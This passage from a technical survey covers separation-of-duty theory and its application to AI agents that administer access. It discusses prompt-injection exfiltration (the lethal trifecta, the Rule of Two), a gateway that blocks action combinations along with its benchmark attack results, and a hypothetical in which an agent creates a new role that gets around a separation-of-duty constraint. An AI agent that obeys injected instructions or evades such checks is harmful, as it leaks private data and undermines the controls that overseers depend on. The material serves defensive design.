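A voucher has perhaps a dozen steps, so it can carry its whole history. But Sandhu points out that a bank account may receive hundreds of debits and credits while the organisation employs only a few dozen clerks, so requiring a different person for each would paralyse it. He therefore allows long-lived records to change only as a consequence of steps on short-lived ones. For example, an account is debited only when a clerk issues a cheque against a properly approved voucher.

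The same division fits access administration fairly well. Finance's membership list is a long-lived record, and a ticket is a short-lived one. If the list could change only through a ticket whose history showed different people requesting and approving the change, nobody could approve their own access. This rule would still allow the fourth ticket, which completed the set of permissions held by Alice and Bob, because the history of Bob's ticket doesn't include Alice's. Sandhu allows a rule to check a related record, so that a supervisor who created an account cannot approve cheques drawn on it, but somebody has to specify how the records are connected.

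When programs make the decisions, Sandhu also wanted three separate programs to prepare, approve and issue the cheque, with a rule that no single programmer may modify all three. Sandhu disagreed with a view at the time that one program could do all three steps as long as its programmer didn't use it in production. Under Sandhu's rule, the separation would apply to the people who write, maintain and install the software. For a company that automates its approvals with a language model, it would extend naturally to the people who write the model's instructions.

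### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

An agent's capabilities can also be dangerous in combination. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three such capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker can use prompt injection in a web page or an email to make it send out the private data.

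This is a toxic combination held by one agent. People can easily create it by accident when they connect tools from different makers, and sometimes a single tool provides all of it. For example, a connector for the code-hosting site GitHub could read public issues, which anyone can file, read private repositories, and create pull requests that exposed the private data. Willison advises users to avoid the combination entirely. Products that detect malicious instructions often advertise a success rate of about 95%, which he considers a failing grade in web security because an attacker can keep trying.

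Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this advice into a rule for developers. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

In Meta's example, an attacker tries to hijack an email assistant with a spam message. The developer can break the attack at different points by letting the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, by keeping it away from private data, or by letting it send new messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

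The rule has the form of a DMER constraint on three capabilities, but ending a session helps more here than it did with Carl. Meta counts a session as new when the agent starts with a fresh context window, the text the model works from. Any malicious instructions in the old text are then gone, whereas Carl's order remained in the purchasing system after he logged out. The benefit is lost if the agent saves the instructions in a file or memory that its next session reads.

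An agent may also change its properties during a session if the change breaks an attack path. For example, it could start by browsing the internet without access to anything private, then switch permanently to internal systems with external communication disabled.

An access-administration agent that reads free-text tickets has all three properties. Anyone who can file a ticket can supply untrusted text, the agent works on a sensitive system, and each grant changes that system's state. Meta's rule would therefore not let it run without a person's approval or another reliable means of validation. The company could remove property A by replacing free text with a form that offers fixed choices, but the agent would then handle only requests that fit those choices.

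A fully compliant agent could still approve the six tickets, because none of them contained malicious text. Meta says that the rule does not protect against an agent's mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a compliant design can still fail if a user blindly confirms a warning. The rule may also be too lenient for the attacks it does target. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison objected that combining untrusted input with the power to change state can do harm even without access to private data.

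### Composition closure

The Rule of Two restricts an agent's capabilities in advance, even if the agent would never have combined them. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) instead lets an agent hold conflicting capabilities and blocks the action that would combine them, an approach it calls composition closure. For example, an agent may be allowed both to read confidential documents and to send external email, but once it has read a confidential document, it can't send external email for the rest of that session.

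Each agent works within a scope, S = (R, A, D, X):

- R is the set of resources it may use.
- A is the set of action types it may carry out, such as reading or sending externally.
- D is the set of data classifications it may handle.
- X is the set of pairs of action types that it may not combine.

When one agent delegates work to another, software outside both agents calculates the new scope:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

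When one agent delegates to another, the second agent gets only the resources, actions and data that both agents' scopes allow, and it is bound by the prohibitions in both. Suppose the first agent may not combine reading with external sending, and the second agent's own role bars it from combining reading with deleting. The second agent may then not use either combination. Delegation can never add permissions or remove prohibitions, so an agent cannot escape a rule by passing the work on.

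A gateway between the agents and their tools enforces the scope. It records every action type used in the session and compares each new request with that record. If an agent has read a document and then asks to send an external email, the gateway finds the pair in X and refuses the request. The agent cannot erase or forge the record because the gateway keeps it.

Prohibiting pairs of actions is not always enough. An agent could read a document, write its contents to another file and send that file to a colleague without completing a prohibited pair. Muruaga's implementation can therefore also prohibit longer ordered sequences, and it refuses the action that would complete one. The gateway has other checks, including an approval requirement for high-impact actions and a comparison with the task the user declared at the start.

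### The soundness theorem

Muruaga proves that if every prohibited outcome, such as a data leak, requires at least one pair of action types in X, then no sequence of individually admitted actions can produce such an outcome. The agents would have to complete a pair in X, but the gateway would refuse the later action because the earlier one would already be in the record.

The guarantee depends on three assumptions:

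- X is complete, so it covers every outcome that the company wants to prevent.
- The gateway admits actions one at a time. Otherwise two sub-agents could each pass the check before the record showed what the other was doing, much as two copies of an agent could give Carl conflicting roles.
- X stays the same throughout the session. A user's declared task may lift a prohibition by explicitly authorising both actions, but the system has to settle this before the session begins, where the model cannot influence it.

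Completeness is by far the hardest to achieve. The theorem shows that the gateway enforces the list correctly, but the company still has to think of everything that belongs on it. Muruaga's coverage score checks the list only against harmful outcomes that somebody has already identified.

### What the tests found

Muruaga tested the system on three public benchmarks. For InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench, Muruaga replayed recorded attacks and checked whether the gateway would have blocked the attacker's tool. For AgentDojo, in which agents carry out office, banking, travel and Slack tasks, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one. This simulates a model completely controlled by an attacker, so the result doesn't depend on the model's ability to resist.

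| Benchmark | Type of attack | Success without the system | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Data theft | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent | Direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | Disruptive | 100% | 0% |
| Agent Security Bench | Stealthy | 100% | 30% |
| AgentDojo | Exfiltration (sending data or money out) | 75–100%, depending on the attack | 0% |
| AgentDojo | Destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% |
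| AgentDojo | Manipulation | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Rules checked at run time work best against attacks that need a combination of actions. Most of the direct-harm attacks in InjecAgent succeeded because they needed only one action, which the agent was allowed to take. In AgentDojo, the check against the declared task accounted for the fall in destruction and manipulation, and the ban on combinations accounted for most of the fall in exfiltration.

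Small errors in the rules had large effects. When Muruaga removed one pair from X, the success rate of data theft in InjecAgent rose from 0% to 39.9%. The stealthy attacks that still succeeded in Agent Security Bench used two data-export tools that the classifier had labelled as ordinary writing. With the correct label, an existing rule would have blocked both. In AgentDojo, 18 of 609 attacks succeeded. Four deleted files because no rule prohibited reading followed by deleting, and the other 14 used the same type of action as the user's real task.

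The protection also made the agents less useful. Across 949 combinations of tasks and attacks, the share of user tasks the agent completed fell by 13.9 percentage points under the strict settings, and by 8.6 points when the test simulated a person approving high-impact actions. The drop was largest in banking, from 68.8% to 50.0% under the strict settings, while in travel it was only 4 points.

The full check was fast, taking 0.05 milliseconds at the median and 0.24 milliseconds at the 99th percentile on an idle laptop-class processor. These figures exclude network delays and the model's own running time.

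Muruaga designed the additional attacks on the system without an outside team, and none of the tests involved a company's real operations. The paper's AgentDojo comparison also suggests that other methods can achieve the main result. Progent, which controls an agent's individual tool calls through written policies, likewise reduced successful attacks to 0% when people wrote its policies by hand, with about the same effect on usefulness.

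### How new is the idea?

Muruaga says that RBAC and other classical models lack composition closure. The paper discusses DMER constraints and the Chinese Wall policy, under which someone who has seen one company's data may not see a competitor's. It cites neither Sandhu's expressions nor Nash and Poland's rule, although both already checked each request against a record of earlier actions. Bertino and colleagues had rules of nearly the same form as Muruaga's, which barred anyone who had performed one type of task in a refund from performing another.

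In *Relationships, Paths and Principal Matching*, Crampton and Sellwood (2018) add each access decision to a graph of people and objects, so that later decisions can depend on earlier ones. In their university example, once a teaching assistant has graded a piece of coursework, its author can no longer change it.

The basic idea is therefore nearly four decades old, and Muruaga's contribution is to adapt it to agents. Nash and Poland's rule considers one data item at a time, whereas composition closure can connect reading a document with sending an unrelated email. Muruaga also lets prohibitions accumulate along a chain of agents, which the older rules did not do.

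The rules also differ in what they allow. When Sandhu's system stops Tom from issuing a cheque, Harry can issue it instead. Composition closure applies to the whole session, so it stops the second action whichever agent attempts it. Unless the declared task permits the combination, the rule bans it outright rather than requiring a second party to take part. This works for preventing data theft, which a company doesn't want two agents to commit together either, but it works badly for purchasing, where the company wants every purchase to reach the payment step, with someone else making the payment.

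### The gap between sessions

Muruaga's system keeps a separate record for each session, so it has the same gap that made DMER constraints fail. An agent can read a confidential document in one session and send its contents in the next, if it can store them in between. The system blocked 23 of the 24 attack variants that Muruaga designed to reach a prohibited outcome, and the one it missed was split across two sessions. Muruaga acknowledges this limitation, assumes that attackers cannot operate across sessions, and leaves a longer-lasting record to future work. Sandhu's vouchers don't have this problem, because the history stays with the voucher however many times people log in and out.

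The gap is particularly serious for an access-administration agent because the access it grants outlasts the session. If the agent starts a new session for each ticket, the record is empty each time, so the agent can add Carl to Engineering in one session and to Finance in the next.

A longer record would not be enough, because all six tickets involve the same type of action, assigning a role. The company could define a separate action type for each role and prohibit the agent from combining "assign Engineering" with "assign Finance". This would stop the agent from giving Carl both roles, but it would also stop it from assigning Engineering to Carl and Finance to somebody else, because the record contains only action types, not who received each role. Muruaga places checks on the details of individual tool calls outside the system's scope.

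The direct check against e1 and e2 already covers the grants themselves, but Bob's case requires a lasting record of who placed each order. The payment software has to check that record whenever somebody tries to pay, no matter how long ago the agent moved that person to Finance.

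## How hard is it to check the rules?

Checking each grant directly against the firm's policies would have stopped tickets 4 and 6, but a firm can only do this every time if the check doesn't take too much computation. Li and colleagues prove that the problem is coNP-complete, so in the worst case the check takes a great deal of computation.

A yes-or-no question belongs to the class coNP if every "no" answer has short evidence that a computer can verify in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Naming Alice and Bob is enough to show that the purchasing firm is unsafe under e1, since anyone can combine their permissions and find all four. Showing that a firm is safe seems to require ruling out every pair of employees. A coNP-complete question is in coNP and at least as hard as every other question in the class. Nobody knows an algorithm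 that answers such a question in polynomial time on every input, and none exists unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

The proof relies on a puzzle called set cover. It gives a list of items, some sets that each contain a few of the items, and a budget B, and it asks whether B of the sets together contain every item. Li and colleagues turn any such puzzle into an access-control question:

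- Each item becomes a permission.
- Each set becomes a user who holds the permissions in it.
- The minimum number of people, k, becomes B + 1.

The state is unsafe exactly when k−1 users together hold every permission, which is equivalent to B sets covering every item. A fast safety check could therefore solve any set cover problem quickly, and set cover is a standard example of a problem with no known fast solution. In the purchasing firm, Alice's set is goods and payment, Bob's is invoice and order, and Carl's is order alone. With a budget of two, Alice's and Bob's sets cover everything. The proof needs only one role per permission and no role hierarchy, so the problem remains hard even when the roles are simple.

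Checking gets harder as k grows. If k is 2, the software only has to check each user's permissions separately. For larger values, the obvious method checks every group of k−1 users, and its running time is exponential only in k.

### Are the constraints the right ones?

SMER constraints, which apply to one user at a time, are easy to check whatever their limits. A full check takes time proportional to the number of users times the number of roles times the number of constraints. When one user gains a role, the software only needs to recheck that user.

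Before constraints can replace the direct check, someone has to establish that they enforce the policy. Li and colleagues prove that this is also coNP-complete, even when every constraint is a pair of mutually exclusive roles and the policy only forbids one person from holding all the listed permissions. The result surprised them because researchers had relied on such constraints for years without questioning them.

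Checking the rules is hard because a user can often get the same permission through several roles. The proof starts from a logic puzzle with true-or-false variables. Some conditions require at least one of three variables to be true, and others forbid two variables from both being true. Each variable becomes a role, and "true" means that a certain user belongs to it. Each condition of the first kind becomes a permission carried by three roles, and each of the second kind becomes a pair of roles that no user may hold together. A solution to the puzzle is then a list of roles that would give one user every permission without breaking any constraint. The constraints enforce the policy only if the puzzle has no solution, and finding out whether it has one is NP-complete.

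The translation also works in the other direction, which gives administrators a practical tool. Programs called SAT solvers search for solutions to logic puzzles of this kind, and they handle most instances efficiently despite the bad worst case. To test whether the purchasing firm's constraints enforce e2, the solver looks for one person who meets four conditions:

- To order goods, the person belongs to Engineering or Quality.
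- To pay, the person belongs to Finance.
- Under c2, the person does not belong to both Engineering and Finance.
- Under c3, the person does not belong to both Quality and Finance.

The second condition puts the person in Finance. The last two conditions then rule out Engineering and Quality, so the first condition fails. No such person can exist, so the constraints enforce e2. If the administrator had forgotten c3, the solver would have returned the combination of Quality and Finance, which shows exactly what to fix. For e1, the solver would look for two people at once, using a separate copy of each variable for each person.

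The firm doesn't need to repeat this test for ordinary tickets, which only change who belongs to which role. It does need to repeat it when someone attaches one of the policy's permissions to a role or places one role above another. The test's size depends on the number of roles, which is usually far smaller than the number of users. Li and colleagues cite a European bank with about 40,000 users and 1,300 roles. Generating the constraints from the policy avoids the test, and they consider this the most promising approach in general. For small k, their complexity results favour the direct check over writing constraints by hand and verifying them, though they say a conclusive comparison would need data from real systems.

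### What a check costs at the moment of a grant

The figures below count the groups to show what the worst case means for an agent about to grant a role. They are calculated for an imaginary company with 10,000 users.

| People required (k) | Groups in a full check | Groups to check after one user gains one role |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 users | 1 user |
| 3 | 49,995,000 pairs | 9,999 pairs |
| 4 | about 1.67 × 10¹¹ triples | 49,985,001 triples |

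The numbers in the last column are much smaller because a grant to Bob changes only Bob's permissions. If the state was safe before, any group that has become dangerous must include him. After one full check at the start, the company needs to check only the groups that contain the person receiving the role. It also has to process grants one at a time, or copies of the agent working in parallel could miss each other's grants. A change to a role itself affects all its members, so the check would have to cover every group that includes any of them.

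Even the full check can take much less computation than the table suggests, because many users are interchangeable. Wang and Li prove in *Direct Static Enforcement of High-Level Security Policies* (2007) that when several users have the same relevant permissions and roles, the software needs to consider only one of them. For a policy that only counts people, roles don't matter, so the software can group users by which of the n listed permissions they hold. There are at most 2ⁿ such groups, or 16 for the four purchasing permissions.

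Two of the 16 profiles need no further work, because users with none of the permissions cannot contribute anything and a user with all four makes the state unsafe immediately. The other 14 form 91 pairs, so after one pass through its list of users, the company can check e1 by looking at those instead of 49,995,000 pairs of users. Wang and Li's result also lets the software ignore anyone whose listed permissions are all held by one other user. After ticket 5 it could ignore Carl, who can only place orders, because Bob can place orders and log invoices.

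Grouping helps less as the list of permissions grows. Twenty permissions allow 1,048,576 profiles, far more than the company has users, although people who get their permissions through a few common roles will share a small number of profiles. The worst case is a concern when a task has a long list of permissions, requires many people, and has users with many different mixes of access. Ordinary business rules are much simpler. The exclusions that Groll and colleagues heard about all involved pairs. For a task like purchasing, computing time doesn't justify letting an agent grant access without the direct check.

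### Policies about who takes part

The policy e1 requires three people but doesn't care which three. A firm may also want one of them to be a supervisor, or two of them to be accountants. Li, Wang and Tripunitara (2005), in *Beyond Separation of Duty*, introduced an algebra for such policies. It has four operators:

| Expression | Who satisfies it |
|---|---|
| Physician ⊔ Nurse | One person who is either |
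| Manager ⊓ Accountant | One person who is both |
| Manager ⊙ Clerk | A manager and a clerk, who may be the same person |
| Clerk ⊗ Clerk | Two different clerks |

The keyword All stands for any user, so All ⊗ All ⊗ All means three different users, and the algebra can express every SSoD policy. Wang and Li use a later version that adds negation, as in ¬Accountant, and a plus sign, as in Accountant⁺, which means a group of any size in which everyone is an accountant. An expression can also list users by name, so a firm could require at least one party to be a particular kind of user, such as a human employee.

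For a purchase, the 2005 paper suggests (Employee ⊗ Supervisor) ⊙ (Accountant ⊗ Accountant). Any group that holds all the permissions for the purchase must then include people who satisfy this formula. Although the formula has four terms, two people are enough if both are accountants and one is also a supervisor, because ⊙ lets the same people satisfy both halves.

Li, Wang and Tripunitara give a simple way to find such surprises by computing how many people can exactly fill an expression. Each half here takes two people. Joining the halves with ⊗ would add the numbers and give four. Joining them with ⊙ lets the two pairs overlap completely, partly or not at all, so the answer is two, three or four. Separation of duty depends on the smallest number, so a firm that wanted three people in every purchase would see that this policy doesn't guarantee them.

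This flexibility makes checking harder. Even deciding whether one group satisfies an expression is NP-complete in general, because the software may have to try many ways of matching people to requirements. *Beyond Separation of Duty* identifies a standard form in which this takes at most cubic time, and the purchasing expression has that form. But to check a whole company, the software must consider every group that holds the permissions, which is coNP-hard. This is true even when the only operator is ⊗, which expresses the central requirement of separation of duty, that different people be involved. Wang and Li found a broad class of policies that can be checked in polynomial time, but none of them can use ⊗.

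Wang and Li also timed a prototype on a desktop computer of the period, using one fairly complicated policy with four roles:

| Permissions | Users | Was the state safe? | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | Yes | 0.047 seconds |
| 10 | 10 | Yes | 1.0 second |
| 10 | 20 | Yes | 5.8 seconds |
| 10 | 40 | Yes | 97.7 seconds |
| 10 | 40 | No | 5.7 seconds |

Doubling the users from 20 to 40 made the check about 17 times slower. The unsafe state took less time to check, probably because the program could stop at the first bad group, while it has to rule out every group before approving a state. Modern computers would run the check faster, but the time would still grow at the same rate as users are added. Wang and Li thought slow checks might be acceptable because access rarely changes, but it changes more often at a company whose agent grants access all day.

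### When the rules stop the work

A policy can also be impossible to satisfy as long as the task can be done. In Wang and Li's example, the task needs two permissions, and the policy requires a clerk, an accountant and a manager, who must be three different people. If each permission has a holder, one or two people together hold both, which is too few to meet the requirement. The policy can therefore be satisfied only if at least one permission has no holder. More generally, a company where nobody has any access satisfies every policy of this kind, but it cannot carry out tasks such as purchasing. *The Authorization Policy Existence Problem* calls this a tension between protecting resources and keeping them available.

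Researchers study this danger through the workflow satisfiability problem, which *Satisfiability and Resiliency in Workflow Systems* (Wang and Li, 2007) defines for tasks made up of steps. Each step has a list of authorised users, and constraints can require, for example, that two steps be done by different people or by the same person. A plan assigns one user to each step, and the problem is to determine whether any plan uses only authorised users and satisfies every constraint.

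Gutin, Kratsch and Wahlström (2014), in *Polynomial Kernels and User Reductions for the Workflow Satisfiability Problem*, give an example with three steps and six users:

| Step | Authorised users | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | u1, u2, u3 | Same person as step 2 |
| 2 | u1, u4, u5 | Same person as step 1 |
| 3 | u1, u6 | Different person from steps 1 and 2 |

Only u1 is authorised for both of the first two steps, so u1 must do both. That rules u1 out of step 3 and leaves only u6. This is the only valid plan, even though every step has at least two authorised users.

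A system that checked each step separately would let u2 start the task, since u2 is authorised for step 1 and has broken no constraint. The task would then be stuck, because step 2 needs the same person and u2 is not authorised for it. *On the Parameterized Complexity and Kernelization of the Workflow Satisfiability Problem* (Crampton, Gutin and Yeo, 2013) describes how to prevent this. Each time someone is about to take a step, the system solves the problem again, treating that person as the only authorised user for the step. It finds no plan in which u2 takes step 1, so it refuses u2 and waits for u1.

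The same example fails if u6 goes on holiday. Wang and Li call a workflow resilient if it can still finish when up to a given number of users are absent. They distinguish three cases, in which users are absent from the start, leave for good partway through, or come and go. Checking resilience is harder still. The first case is NP-hard, and the other two are PSPACE-complete, which puts them among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory. When a workflow lacks resilience, an access-administration agent receives tickets asking for grants to cover absences. Carl's holiday-cover request was one, and a firm with too few eligible people will keep sending them.

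### Few steps, many users

Workflow satisfiability is NP-complete even if every constraint just requires two steps to be done by different people. The proof uses graph colouring, in which each point of a network gets a colour and connected points must have different colours. Points become steps, colours become users, and connections become constraints. Wang and Li point out that the hard cases this produces have many more steps than users, whereas a real company usually has many more users than steps.

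Wang and Li proved that workflow satisfiability is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of steps when the constraints require only that two steps be done by the same person or by different people. This means that the running time is a function that may grow very fast with the number of steps, multiplied by a fixed power of the input size. Crampton and colleagues found a faster algorithm, whose running time for s steps, N users and c constraints is about 2ˢ(c + N²), ignoring smaller factors. They also showed that nobody can improve the dependence on s much unless a widely accepted assumption in complexity theory is false.

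A loan-approval workflow mentioned in *The Authorization Policy Existence Problem* has 13 steps. With 1,000 users, there would be 10³⁹ plans to try. The formula gives about 8 × 10⁹ operations, which is a rough count, not a measured time. Adding a step doubles the number of operations but would multiply the number of plans by 1,000. For some kinds of constraint, Gutin and colleagues can first reduce the list of users to no more than the number of steps, which would cut the 1,000 users to at most 13.

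These results don't cover some reasonable rules. In Wang and Li's example of a university grant proposal, reviewers must have no conflict of interest with the person who prepared the proposal, and the clerk who prepares the budget must come from that person's department. If a company can define any relationship between users, the problem is probably no longer fixed-parameter tractable. A simple search is still possible for a workflow with very few steps, but each extra step multiplies the running time by roughly the number of users.

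The firm's rule that at least three people take part doesn't fit Crampton and colleagues' types of constraint directly. They suggest limiting how many steps each person may take instead. For four steps and a minimum of three people, their formula allows each person one step, so every purchase would need four people. *Algorithms for the workflow satisfiability problem engineered for counting constraints* (Cohen, Crampton and colleagues, 2018) avoids this with an algorithm that can use the three-person rule as it stands. In tests on artificial workflows, the algorithm did better than SAT4J, a general-purpose solver, on heavily constrained cases. SAT4J could not solve several of these, usually because it ran out of memory, but it was usually faster when there were few constraints. A company whose agent has to recheck a workflow at every step might reasonably keep both solvers.

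### The smallest possible staff

A firm may also want to know the fewest people it needs to fill every role without breaking its constraints. *Impact of Multiple t-t SMER Constraints on Minimum User Requirement in RBAC* (2014) shows that this problem is NP-complete and solves it through graph colouring. When each constraint covers two roles, the graph has a point for each role and a line between any two roles that the same person can't hold, and each colour represents a person. Larger constraints leave a choice of which roles to keep apart, so the method first uses a rule of thumb to pick a promising graph and then colours it.

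In the purchasing firm, c1 connects Warehouse, Accounting and Finance to one another, so no fewer than three people will do. Three are also enough to run all five departments:

- One person works only in Finance.
- Another belongs to Warehouse and Engineering.
- The third belongs to Accounting and Quality.

If every pair of departments were exclusive, the firm would need five. A software company faces a similar question when it designs a workflow before knowing who will use it. Crampton and colleagues assume that everyone is authorised for every step and find the smallest workable number of users by repeatedly halving the range of possibilities. For 13 steps, they need to solve the satisfiability problem at most four times.

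Choosing the best group is often harder than checking one already chosen. *Before Agents Act* (2026) reports the same pattern for systems that gather evidence from several sources, which it calls witnesses. Checking that a given set of witnesses can withstand a small, fixed number of faults takes polynomial time, but choosing the cheapest set that meets every requirement is NP-hard. An agent could therefore use any method to search for a staffing plan, as long as ordinary code checks the plan before anyone receives a role.

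## What if the agent can also change the roles and the rules?

So far the agent has only moved people in and out of roles that someone else designed. Some agents can do more. One at Meta, for example, configures a team's access rules without waiting for a request.

Suppose the purchasing firm has rearranged its staff so that all its constraints hold. Alice belongs to Warehouse, Bob to Accounting and Quality, Carl to Engineering, and a new colleague, Dana, to Finance. Dana goes on leave, and Carl's manager again offers him as cover. Constraint c2 bars Carl from Finance, so to meet the request, the agent instead creates a role called Procurement Cover, gives it the order and payment permissions, and assigns it to Carl.

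Every SMER constraint still holds, because none of them mentions the new role. But Carl can now order goods and pay for them alone, which violates e2. The agent may not have meant to evade anything, since administrators often create temporary roles for holiday cover.

Adding a constraint can't properly fix this, because SMER constraints can't separate permissions that a single role carries. If Procurement Cover is senior to Employee, as the firm's departments are, a constraint can make the two roles mutually exclusive, but then nobody can ever hold Procurement Cover.

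A smaller role would cause the same problem. Suppose the agent creates a role called Payment Cover, which carries only the payment permission, and assigns it to Carl. He already has the order permission through Engineering, so he again has both permissions. If Alice gets the role instead, she and Bob together hold all four permissions, which violates e1. Kuhn's complete exclusion would have ruled out both new roles, because Finance already carries the payment permission, but the firm doesn't follow that rule.

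### Which checks still work?

An administrator can change access in several ways, and each check covers only some of them. In the table below, "testing the constraints again" means using a SAT solver to find out whether they still enforce the policies.

| The agent's change | SMER constraints | Testing the constraints again | Direct check against e1 and e2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigns Carl to Finance | Block it | Not needed | Blocks it |
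| Adds payment to Engineering | Miss it | Finds the gap | Blocks it, because Carl is an engineer |
| Creates Procurement Cover | Miss it | Finds the gap | Blocks it when someone joins the role |
| Makes Engineering senior to Finance | Block it, if the software rechecks every engineer | Finds no gap, because c2 now bars everyone from Engineering | Blocks it |
| Deletes c2 | Miss it, so Carl can join Finance | Finds the gap | Still keeps Carl out of Finance |
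| Deletes e2 | Keep working until the agent deletes them too | No longer covers e2 | No longer covers e2 |

The direct check works best because it looks at what people would be able to do, however they got their permissions. Li and colleagues apply it to new role assignments, new permissions for a role and new links in the hierarchy. A firm that runs it only when somebody joins a role can miss a violation, because the agent could put Carl in an empty role and add the permissions afterwards.

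If an agent can edit the constraints themselves, the firm has to retest them after each edit, as well as after changes to the hierarchy or to a role's permissions.

History-based SoD offers some protection even after the agent has deleted e2. The payment software would still block Carl from paying for his own order, unless the agent can also change that software's rules.

### Looking more than one step ahead

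If every change has to pass the direct check, no sequence of changes can lead to an unsafe state, because each change starts from a safe state and must end in one. But some changes may bypass the check, and a company may want to know what an agent could do with a privilege before granting it. Both are reasons for safety analysis, which examines whether any allowed sequence of administrative changes can lead to a forbidden state of access.

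*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proved that no algorithm can determine, for every system, whether a right can leak to a user or program that lacks it. The paper models a system as a table with a row for each subject, such as a user or a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. A command tests whether certain rights are present, then changes the table through a series of simple operations, each of which adds or deletes a right or creates or destroys a subject or an object. A right leaks if some sequence of commands can put it in a cell that lacked it.

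The proof shows that such a table can imitate any Turing machine, a theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape:

- Each square of the tape becomes a subject, which "owns" the subject for the next square.
- The symbol written on a square becomes a right that the subject has over itself.
- The machine's current state becomes another right, which moves from subject to subject as the machine moves along the tape.
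- When the machine reaches new tape, a command creates a new subject.

The right that represents a Turing machine's final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can predict this for every Turing machine, so none can decide safety for every access-control system.

It may still be possible to analyse a particular company's system despite this result. Harrison and colleagues give an algorithm for systems in which each command performs only one operation. No command can then both create an object and grant rights to it, which limits how long the shortest route to a leak can be. The problem is NP-complete in this case. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found that the original proof wrongly ignored deletions, which can matter because they empty cells that later commands fill again. Their corrected proof confirms that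 the problem is NP-complete.

The restriction is severe, because even creating a file normally takes two operations, one to make the file and one to record its owner, and creating Procurement Cover takes at least three. Forbidding the creation of new subjects and objects also makes safety decidable, but the problem is then PSPACE-complete.

Harrison and colleagues also point out that the test is useful only if the analyst first excludes the people trusted not to misuse their rights. Otherwise, the answer is always "unsafe", since an owner can give a file to anyone. If a company treats its access-administration agent as trusted, the analysis leaves out the risk that the company is worried about.

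### Analysing administrators' rules

In *Practical Safety in Flexible Access Control Models*, Jaeger and Tidswell describe two responses to the 1976 result. Some researchers restricted the model until they could prove safety in general, but companies didn't adopt these models, partly because they were hard to use. Others kept a flexible model and added constraints that software checks for each state, but the languages for writing these constraints were too complex for typical administrators. An AI agent might write the constraints fluently, but that would not help the person who has to approve them.

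RBAC researchers took a narrower path by studying only the rules that say who may assign whom to which role. Li and Tripunitara, in *Security Analysis in Role-Based Access Control*, proposed this kind of analysis so that an organisation could delegate administration and still keep the security properties it wanted. Jha, Li and colleagues, in *Towards Formal Verification of Role-Based Access Control Policies*, use three kinds of rule:

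- An assignment rule states which administrators may add people to a role, and which roles those people must already have or lack.
- A revocation rule states which administrators may remove people from a role.
- A SMER constraint limits which roles a person may combine.

The analyst names the trusted administrators and asks whether the remaining administrators could get a given user into a given role. To test for a combination of roles, the analyst adds an artificial role that only someone who holds every role in the combination may join, and asks whether anyone can join it. This covers e2, which concerns one person at a time, but not e1, which concerns pairs.

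| Rules in the system | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| All three kinds, with any conditions | PSPACE-complete |
| No revocation | NP-complete |
| No constraints, and no condition that a person must lack a role | Polynomial time |
| No conditions on assignment, but revocation and constraints allowed | Polynomial time |

Mutually exclusive roles are enough to make the problem hard when role assignments also have conditions. If no roles exclude each other and no assignment requires a person to lack a role, gaining one role never closes off another, so the analyst can keep adding roles until no more are available. Otherwise, a person may have to leave one role to enter another, perhaps many times, and the shortest route to a forbidden role can be exponentially long. A firm's separation of duty constraints therefore make it harder to predict what its administrators could do.

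Jha and colleagues still got useful answers from existing software. They tested NuSMV, which explores the possible states of a system, and XSB, which derives facts from logical rules. Neither tool could finish on a random policy with 100 roles and 250 rules. After the researchers removed the rules that could not affect the answer, 20 rules remained and both tools finished in under a second. They also built a policy in which the unsafe state was at least 22 changes away, and both tools found it in under 0.2 seconds after the same pruning. On a smaller random policy that had 57 rules left after pruning, NuSMV took 73 seconds and XSB ran out of memory after 17 minutes.

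These tests assumed that no administrator can appoint another. Ferrara, Madhusudan and Parlato dropped that assumption in *Policy Analysis for Self-administrated Role-Based Access Control*, which matters if an agent can give administrative roles to other agents. The obvious method then has to follow every user at once, but they proved that following k+1 users is enough, where k is the number of administrative roles. A hospital policy with 1,092 users and six administrative roles would therefore require following at most seven users. Their pruning method also reduced three artificial policies, each with 40,000 roles and 200,000 rules, to a single role and rule in 15 to 21 minutes. *Automated Symbolic Analysis of ARBAC-Policies* (Armando and Ranise, 2010) presents a method that doesn't fix the number of users or roles in advance.

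Ferrara and colleagues remark that when the administrators are computer programs, an attacker can exploit them without needing them to collude. The agent may also find a dangerous route while trying to be helpful. *Policy analysis for Administrative Role-Based Access Control* connects policy analysis to planning, the branch of AI concerned with finding sequences of actions that reach a goal. An agent trying to get Carl payment access by Monday is solving much the same problem as the analyst.

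None of these analyses would have predicted Procurement Cover. Jha and colleagues assume that only trusted users change the role hierarchy or the permissions attached to roles, and that those users run the analysis before making any changes. Ferrara and colleagues also consider only who belongs to which role.

### The 2025 result for NGAC

*Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model* (Tan, Davies and colleagues, 2025) studies a system in which administrators can change much more. Next-generation access control (NGAC) is an American standard that represents access as a network of one-way links. These lead from users to user attributes, then to resource attributes, then to resources. Each link from a user attribute to a resource attribute carries a label such as "read", and a user has that kind of access to a resource if a path with that label connects them. Commands add and remove links, and a command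 can require that certain other links be absent.

Tan and colleagues call a system safe if no sequence of commands can give any user any new access. They prove that deciding this is coNP-complete when the number of possible users, attributes and resources is finite and each command performs one operation. The proof starts from 3-colouring, the NP-complete version of graph colouring that allows only three colours. It has two steps:

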